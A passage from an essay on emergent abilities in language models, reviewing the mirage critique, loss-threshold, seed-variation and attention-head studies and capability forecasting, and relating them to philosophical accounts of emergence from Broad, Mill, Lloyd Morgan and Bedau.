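Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in networks that process images. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. Other networks learned to classify handwritten characters, and their steady progress looked sudden when they got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly. These experiments confirm the mathematical result that a metric can create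 a jump, but they cannot show what caused the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues proposed comparing models by their loss instead of their size. A small model trained on more text can match a larger one trained on less. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tested them repeatedly during training, and plotted their scores on 12 tests against their loss at each point. The three models fell on nearly the same curve, so a model's size seemed to matter mainly through its effect on loss.

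On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. These four were MMLU (four-option exam questions in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the right answer also stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, as the mirage critique would predict, but Du and colleagues found that this improvement did not reflect knowledge of the answers. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors over all the options, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75. A confidently wrong model scores worse, and it can improve just by becoming less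 confident. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

This is a serious problem for the LaMDA test, because a Brier score can improve smoothly without the model getting better at the task. But Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, after which scores climb gradually, rather than a leap. They did not repeat the check on the mathematics problems. The figure of 2.2 also does not carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

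### Runs that differ only in their seed

Researchers usually train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size, identical except for the random seed, a number that sets things like the parameters' starting values. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed, with few in between.

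As the models got larger, the share of successful runs grew gradually. A researcher who trained only one model per size could still see a sudden jump if a failed run was followed by a successful one, or a smooth curve if successive runs fell in the same group. The runs still split into failed and successful groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on loss. There was also a real minimum size, since models with only one layer never learned the general method, however wide they were.

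Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues took a finished model with half a billion parameters, reset part of it at random, and trained it further on news articles mixed with exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, some runs scored close to zero on MMLU and others scored 25% or more. Random guessing would score 25%, so the failed runs had not learned to answer in the required format. The experiment shows that learning a format can be all or nothing, but it does not show the same for knowledge or reasoning.

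These results may explain why surveys of many models find no jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that compared 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any benchmark. If different models acquire an ability at different sizes, their average score will rise gradually even if each model acquires it suddenly.

The most direct challenge to the mirage critique is *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026). They studied Pythia, a public family of models with saved copies from throughout training, using ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to predict a single token to continue a repeated sequence. With L = 1, p^L is just p, so the scoring can't make a gradual improvement look sudden. Yet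 the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten did at each of the two largest sizes.

Baherwani and colleagues also traced the jump to attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. The jump came when several heads began to focus on the relevant tokens instead of spreading their attention evenly. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, that version recovered most of the missing performance. So p itself can rise suddenly, contrary to the mirage critique's assumption. However, the tasks were simple, the models were small, and the jumps occurred during training rather than between model sizes.

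### Predicting abilities before training

Schaeffer and two colleagues claimed in 2023 that continuous metrics make progress predictable as well as smooth. The three revised this claim the following year, in a paper with six other researchers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five model families on multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the log-probability of the right answer tracked training computation closely for about 90% of the questions. Once the researchers compared the right answer with the other options, this was true of only about 40%, and using the Brier score, a continuous metric, did not restore the relationship. A model's choice also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. If the probability of the right answer doubles from 1% to 2% while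 that of a wrong one rises from 0.5% to 3% (invented figures), the model now chooses the wrong answer even though it has improved on the right one.

Such irregularities are common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend.

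The best forecasts are nevertheless quite good. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple fitted a simple formula to benchmark scores: −ln Q = A/C^α. Q is accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is training computation, and A and α are positive constants for each benchmark. The formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than any in the fitted data, with an average error of about 2 percentage points across 12 benchmarks.

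A curve of this kind can look like emergence. If α were 0.5, a fourfold increase in computation would halve −ln Q, so successive fourfold increases could take accuracy from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. One could therefore, in principle, use the very low early scores to predict the apparent jump. But Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance as too noisy, so their method predicts how an ability will grow once it is visible, but not when it will first appear.

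Predicting the first appearance is harder. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes one approach. Finetuning, which is extra training on a particular task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more finetuning makes it appear in still weaker ones. Researchers can use this pattern to estimate when the ability will appear without finetuning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predictions for individual training runs of small models, made about 15% of the training run in advance. This method depends on a change inside the model that is known to precede the ability, and nobody has identified such a change for most abilities that matter. It also can't make a prediction until training has begun.

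No published method has been shown to reliably predict, before a leading model is trained, when it will gain an ability that smaller models do not visibly have. Loss is much easier to forecast and is a useful but imperfect guide to ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tests. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Small-Scale Experiments*, where they assume, based on earlier experiments, that models trained on the same data to the same loss will have the same abilities. But they accept that these abilities are often hard to know in advance, so a developer may know roughly what loss a planned model will reach without knowing what it will be able to do.

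## What the emergentists' distinctions show about the dispute over language models

A developer who cannot tell what a planned model will be able to do is in a different position from a chemist who has never seen a sample of silver chloride, though the two may seem alike. The chemist starts from the elements that make up the compound, while the developer starts from other, smaller models. The emergentists wrote about the chemist's problem and never discussed language models, so any conclusion about such models drawn from their tests is an application of their ideas.

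### Parts and smaller models

Broad asked whether someone who knew the parts of a thing could deduce how it behaves. In a language model, the parts are the parameters and the simple operations that use them. Wei and colleagues asked whether someone who knew the scores of small models could predict the score of a large one. This is a different question, because small models are not parts of a large one. An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also separates these questions. It counts every ability of a neural network as emergent in the older sense, because programmers specify only the network's structure and the training procedure. It treats sudden jumps in ability as models grow as a different meaning that became common later.

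Because the two questions are separate, their answers can combine in four ways:

| | Predictable by extrapolation | Not predictable by extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Deducible in theory | The training loss of a larger model | Three-digit addition in 2022 |
| Not deducible in theory | A smell whose strength follows a known trend | The first encounter with the smell of ammonia |

A model's loss and its answers to addition problems both follow from its parameters by arithmetic. Researchers could predict the loss of larger models by extending the curve from smaller ones, but the smaller GPT-3 models' addition scores gave little indication of how well the largest would do.

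In the case of the smell with a known trend, someone has smelled ammonia at several weak concentrations and noticed how quickly the smell gets stronger. They can predict roughly how strong the next concentration will smell, although on Broad's view nobody could have deduced that ammonia would smell at all. Broad allowed such predictions because he thought that a law learned from some samples of a substance applies to further samples. He might still have objected to the example. He held that nobody could form the idea of sky-blue just by thinking about other shades, and someone who regards each strength of a smell as a new quality could say the same about smells. That objection would leave one cell of the table empty, but three-digit addition would still show that something can be deducible even when extrapolation fails to predict it.

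If the mirage critique is right, addition belongs in the same cell as loss. Addition does not belong in the bottom row whether the critique or the replies to it are right, because nobody in the dispute denies that a model's output follows from its parameters.

The best case for a closer link rests on Broad's phrase "other wholes". Broad lets his reasoner study the parts wherever else they occur, and a large model's operations also occur in smaller models. If smaller models count as other wholes, a failure to predict an ability from them looks like evidence that the ability is emergent in Broad's sense.

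Small models qualify as a different kind of whole, though this is not obvious. Broad excluded wholes with the same kinds of parts in the same kind of relation, and a small model often has the same design as a large one. But he also required every whole of the relevant kind to have the property in question, and a shared design does not guarantee that. Zhao and colleagues trained models of identical design and size, and some learned to add while others failed. The "relation" therefore has to include the values of the trained parameters, which are different in a small model.

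However, counting small models among the other wholes weakens the case for emergence. Broad's reasoner knows everything about those wholes, not just their test scores. Someone who studied a small model could learn each operation and how the operations combine, and both stay the same in a large model. Extrapolating from scores leaves out this knowledge. Its failure would support emergence in Broad's sense only if predictions from full knowledge of the small models failed as well.

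Broad thought that even if chemistry was emergent, chemists might find a regular change when they replaced chlorine with bromine or iodine. This is the closest thing in his work to a scaling curve. By the same reasoning, a smooth trend across a series of models does not show that their abilities are mechanistic. That depends on whether anyone could deduce them from the parts.

### The archangel and the network

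Suppose that Broad's archangel knows a model's parameters, the question, and the random draws used to choose each token. The archangel can compute each layer by multiplication and addition, find the first token of the answer, add it to the text, and repeat. It can answer every question on a benchmark this way and mark the answers against the key. None of this requires a law that holds only for large language models. In Broad's terms, a benchmark ability is therefore a reducible characteristic. Simpler things lack it, but it follows from the model's structure and from laws that apply elsewhere, just as a clock's behaviour follows from its structure and such laws.

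The archangel would not need to wait for anyone to train the model, because training is also a calculation. Its result follows from the starting parameters, the training text and its order, and how the computers round numbers.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Vladimír Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, reaches a different conclusion. He argues that neural networks are like the weather and other complex systems, whose behaviour nobody can derive from their components. One of his reasons is that networks are nonlinear, meaning that their output is not just a weighted sum of their inputs. Another is that they are extremely sensitive to small changes. He cites an experiment in which changing one starting parameter by about one part in ten billion affected training as much as replacing all the starting parameters with new random ones. He concludes that nobody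 could deduce, even in principle, what a network has learned in general from a description of each neuron's activity.

Neither reason supports the words "in principle". A nonlinear formula can still be calculated. Sensitivity to the starting point prevents prediction when that point is known only approximately, as with the weather. But a computer stores each parameter as a finite string of digits, and engineers can copy them all exactly. Havlík accepts that a trained network with fixed parameters is deterministic, giving the same output for the same input. He could reply that he means the general ability, not single answers, but a model accepts only a limited length of text, so the number of possible inputs is finite and the archangel could work through them all.

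His argument fits weak emergence better, and he cites that idea. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers a system of small parts and a rule for how they change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly. External conditions include the starting state and any random events, so the definition covers systems that involve chance.

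Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so anyone can calculate that after 4,000 steps it will have moved 1,000 cells. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions. The only known way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run the game, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau thought that even a calculator like Laplace's would have to simulate such a pattern, though much faster than we can.

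A property can be weakly emergent even if the archangel could deduce it from the parts. Bedau proposed weak emergence as an alternative to strong emergence, which he called "uncomfortably like magic". CSET likewise explains that predicting a neural network from its parts is very difficult but not impossible, and that strong emergence does not apply to deep learning.

Even the claim of weak emergence needs more support than Havlík gives it. Bedau's definition requires that no shortcut exist, not just that nobody has found one. Training gave some of Zhao and colleagues' models a general method of addition. Someone who identified such a method in the parameters might be able to prove that the model will add any two numbers correctly, without running it on each pair, just as one can calculate where a glider will go. Whether such shortcuts exist for most abilities is unknown. Some philosophers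 also doubt that Bedau's definition describes anything beyond the limits of our knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes this objection to Wilson (2013) and notes that Bedau meant his definition to be about the world.

### When the parts do not add up

Other emergentists would give different verdicts on the same network. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. Its first unit adds the inputs. Its second unit adds them and subtracts 1, but gives 0 if the result is negative. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's. This is 0 if both inputs are 0, and 1 if only one of them is 1. If both are 1, the units give 2 and 1, so the output is 0 again. The network detects whether exactly one input is 1, which neither unit does by itself.

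By Mill's test, this is not a case of the Composition of Causes. Each input alone raises the output by 1, so if the effects simply added, both together would raise it by 2, but they do not raise it at all. Every useful language model fails the test in the same way, because its layers are not all linear. As Havlík explains, if they were, one could merge them into a single layer, and the network could not learn complicated patterns.

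The tiny network is mechanistic by Broad's test, since anyone can work out by hand what it does, using rules of arithmetic learned elsewhere. A language model differs from it only in requiring far more calculation.

Lewes's position is harder to determine, because his two ideas about emergents conflict here. The joint effect is not a sum, so it should be an emergent. But he also treated the label as provisional until someone finds a formula, and programmers have had the formula for a neural network from the beginning. Lloyd Morgan could not call the network mechanical, because he limited mechanical explanation to effects calculable by adding and subtracting. He would still have needed to find a new kind of relation in it before calling it emergent. Alexander granted that his calculator could predict every movement of matter, which would include the marks on a computer's screen.

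A critic can appeal to Broad to argue that nothing in a language model is emergent, and an enthusiast can appeal to Mill's contrast to argue that all its abilities are, without either of them looking at a scaling curve.

### Smooth curves and sudden jumps

The dispute over language models has mostly been about whether abilities appear suddenly. This is a poor test on Lloyd Morgan's view, since he thought that unbroken change underlies every emergent step. A smooth curve therefore does not refute emergence in his sense. A jump does not establish it either, because mechanics can explain some sudden changes, such as a clock going from silence to noise when it strikes noon.

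Physics also has examples of emergence without a threshold. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) describes temperature as an emergent property that a single particle cannot have. The temperature of a group of N particles is uncertain by a fraction of about 1/√N, which is 10% for 100 particles and 0.1% for a million, so the concept becomes useful gradually. Rizi compares this with language models that gain abilities such as arithmetic only at a sufficient scale. The comparison is loose, because the ability to add is not an average over parameters in the way that temperature is an average over particles.

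In *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2026), the physicist Ross McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that the individual parts lack. He lists discontinuity and unpredictability among the features people associate with emergence, and says that nobody has established whether either is necessary or sufficient for it. Havlík makes a similar point with a thought experiment. If developers had only ever built large models, they would have had no small ones to compare them with and no jump to plot, but the abilities would have arisen in the same way.

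Baherwani and colleagues found a shift in attention behind a jump. This shift comes closer to what Lloyd Morgan was looking for, because it changes how the parts of the model relate to one another, but it would have been just as interesting if it had happened slowly. It also follows from the training calculation, so it lacks the unpredictability he claimed for emergents.

Rylan Schaeffer, the lead author of the mirage paper, connected it with the older idea of emergence in an interview for *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). He said that bigger models perform better, but that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The article's subheading makes the stronger claim that language models are not greater than the sum of their parts.

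This seems to switch from one sense of emergence to another. Schaeffer and his colleagues compared models of different sizes and scored their answers in different ways, but they did not compare any model with its parts. If "sum" has its ordinary meaning, the subheading is false, since even the tiny network above does more than add up what its inputs do separately. If the subheading means that the whole follows from its parts, it is true, but it would be just as true if every ability appeared in a single leap. Schaeffer may only have meant that a large model's ability is an accumulation of many small improvements. His evidence supports that for some tasks, but the phrase about wholes and parts is a misleading way to put it.

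### Acting as if abilities were emergent

The archangel's powers are of little use to anyone who has to work with real models. Broad saw the same problem in chemistry. Whatever the ultimate truth, he wrote, chemists and physiologists "are forced in practice to behave as if" the things they study had emergent properties. AI developers are in much the same situation, because they train a model and then test it to find out what it can do.

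Broad pointed out that chemists cannot be sure they know all of a compound's properties until they have tried it with every other compound and under every condition. A finished language model can likewise have an ability that shows up only with the right input. CSET gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which can make it much better at mathematics without further training. Failing a test therefore usually does not show that a model lacks an ability.

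Broad thought that chemists lacked the law connecting silver and chlorine with silver chloride, whereas AI developers know exactly which operations their models perform. The developers lack a practical way to work out the result before training, and a way to summarise billions of operations afterwards. Broad called mathematical difficulty of this kind a trivial qualification, so by his standards the developers' ignorance is not evidence of emergence.

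A jump in a language model's ability can count as emergent on the view of Hempel and Oppenheim, who held that a property is emergent only relative to a choice of parts, a set of permitted facts about them, and a theory. This view fits Wei and colleagues' claim best, if smaller models take the place of parts. The permitted facts are then the smaller models' scores, and the theory is the method researchers use to extrapolate from them. Addition was emergent relative to exact-match scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead, they changed the permitted facts, and much of the surprise disappeared. Krajewski and colleagues changed the theory by fitting a better formula. On this reading, Wei and colleagues and their critics could both be right, because the jump could have been unpredictable from the published scores but predictable from something else.

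The emergentists' distinctions do not fit this dispute perfectly. The first part of Wei and colleagues' definition, that smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it, states a fact that does not depend on anyone's knowledge or ability to forecast. They then infer that extrapolation from the smaller models could not have predicted the ability, but this does not follow if a finer measure was already improving among those models.

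### Two recent alternatives

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think researchers should look for new coarse-grained representations rather than jumps. They would call an ability emergent only if the model succeeds at the task and such representations help it do so. A coarse-grained description omits most of the detail about a system but still predicts its behavior. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water flows from quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking any molecules. Such a description can become available gradually.

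They also distinguish language models from crystals, whose complex behaviour comes from large numbers of simple, nearly identical parts. In a brain or a language model, learning adjusts each part individually, and much of the complexity comes from the environment or the training text. They conclude that anyone who claims emergence in a language model has to describe both the large-scale property and the small-scale mechanism behind it. Benchmark scores measure only the large-scale property, whether or not the scores rise smoothly.

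This proposal would make the debate more informative by leading researchers to look inside the model, but it does not use Broad's idea of emergence. A clock also has a good coarse-grained description, since one can predict where its hands will be without mentioning its atoms. Krakauer and colleagues accept that all engineered systems have this feature, and say that people rarely call them emergent, since someone designed them. Broad instead excluded clocks because we can deduce what they do. His reason applies to language models even though nobody designed their abilities in detail.

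Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define emergence by what observers with limited computation have to learn. Epiplexity is their measure of how much structure such an observer can extract from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that observer. Suppose that a rule changes a system step by step, and that two observers try to predict its state from the starting point. One of them has far more computing time than the other. The process is emergent if two conditions hold as the system gets larger:

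- for a single step, the difference between the amounts of structure the two observers need stays within fixed limits;
- for many steps, the observer with less time needs more structure than the other, by an amount that grows without limit.

In the Game of Life, an observer with enough time can apply the rule repeatedly. One with less time has to learn about gliders and other patterns, how fast they move, and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their definition, but they tested the idea on a simpler system, a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule. They trained one kind of model to predict the final state directly and another to work out the states in between. With little computation, the direct model did better, and it learned more structure as computation increased. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model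 suddenly did better, probably because it had learned the short rule itself, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply.

The archangel has no limit on computation, so it would never need the patterns. This definition therefore rests entirely on a limit that Broad set aside as trivial. It also gives language models a different role, as the observers, and places the emergence in the data they learn from. To apply it to a model's own abilities, we would have to treat the model as the system and the researchers as observers who lack the computation to run it on every input. For them, "it can add" is a useful pattern in much the same way as a glider is.

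Benchmark scores do not bear on Broad's case about felt qualities, such as the smell of ammonia, because a score depends only on which tokens a model produces. The archangel could deduce every token without knowing whether any feeling accompanied it.
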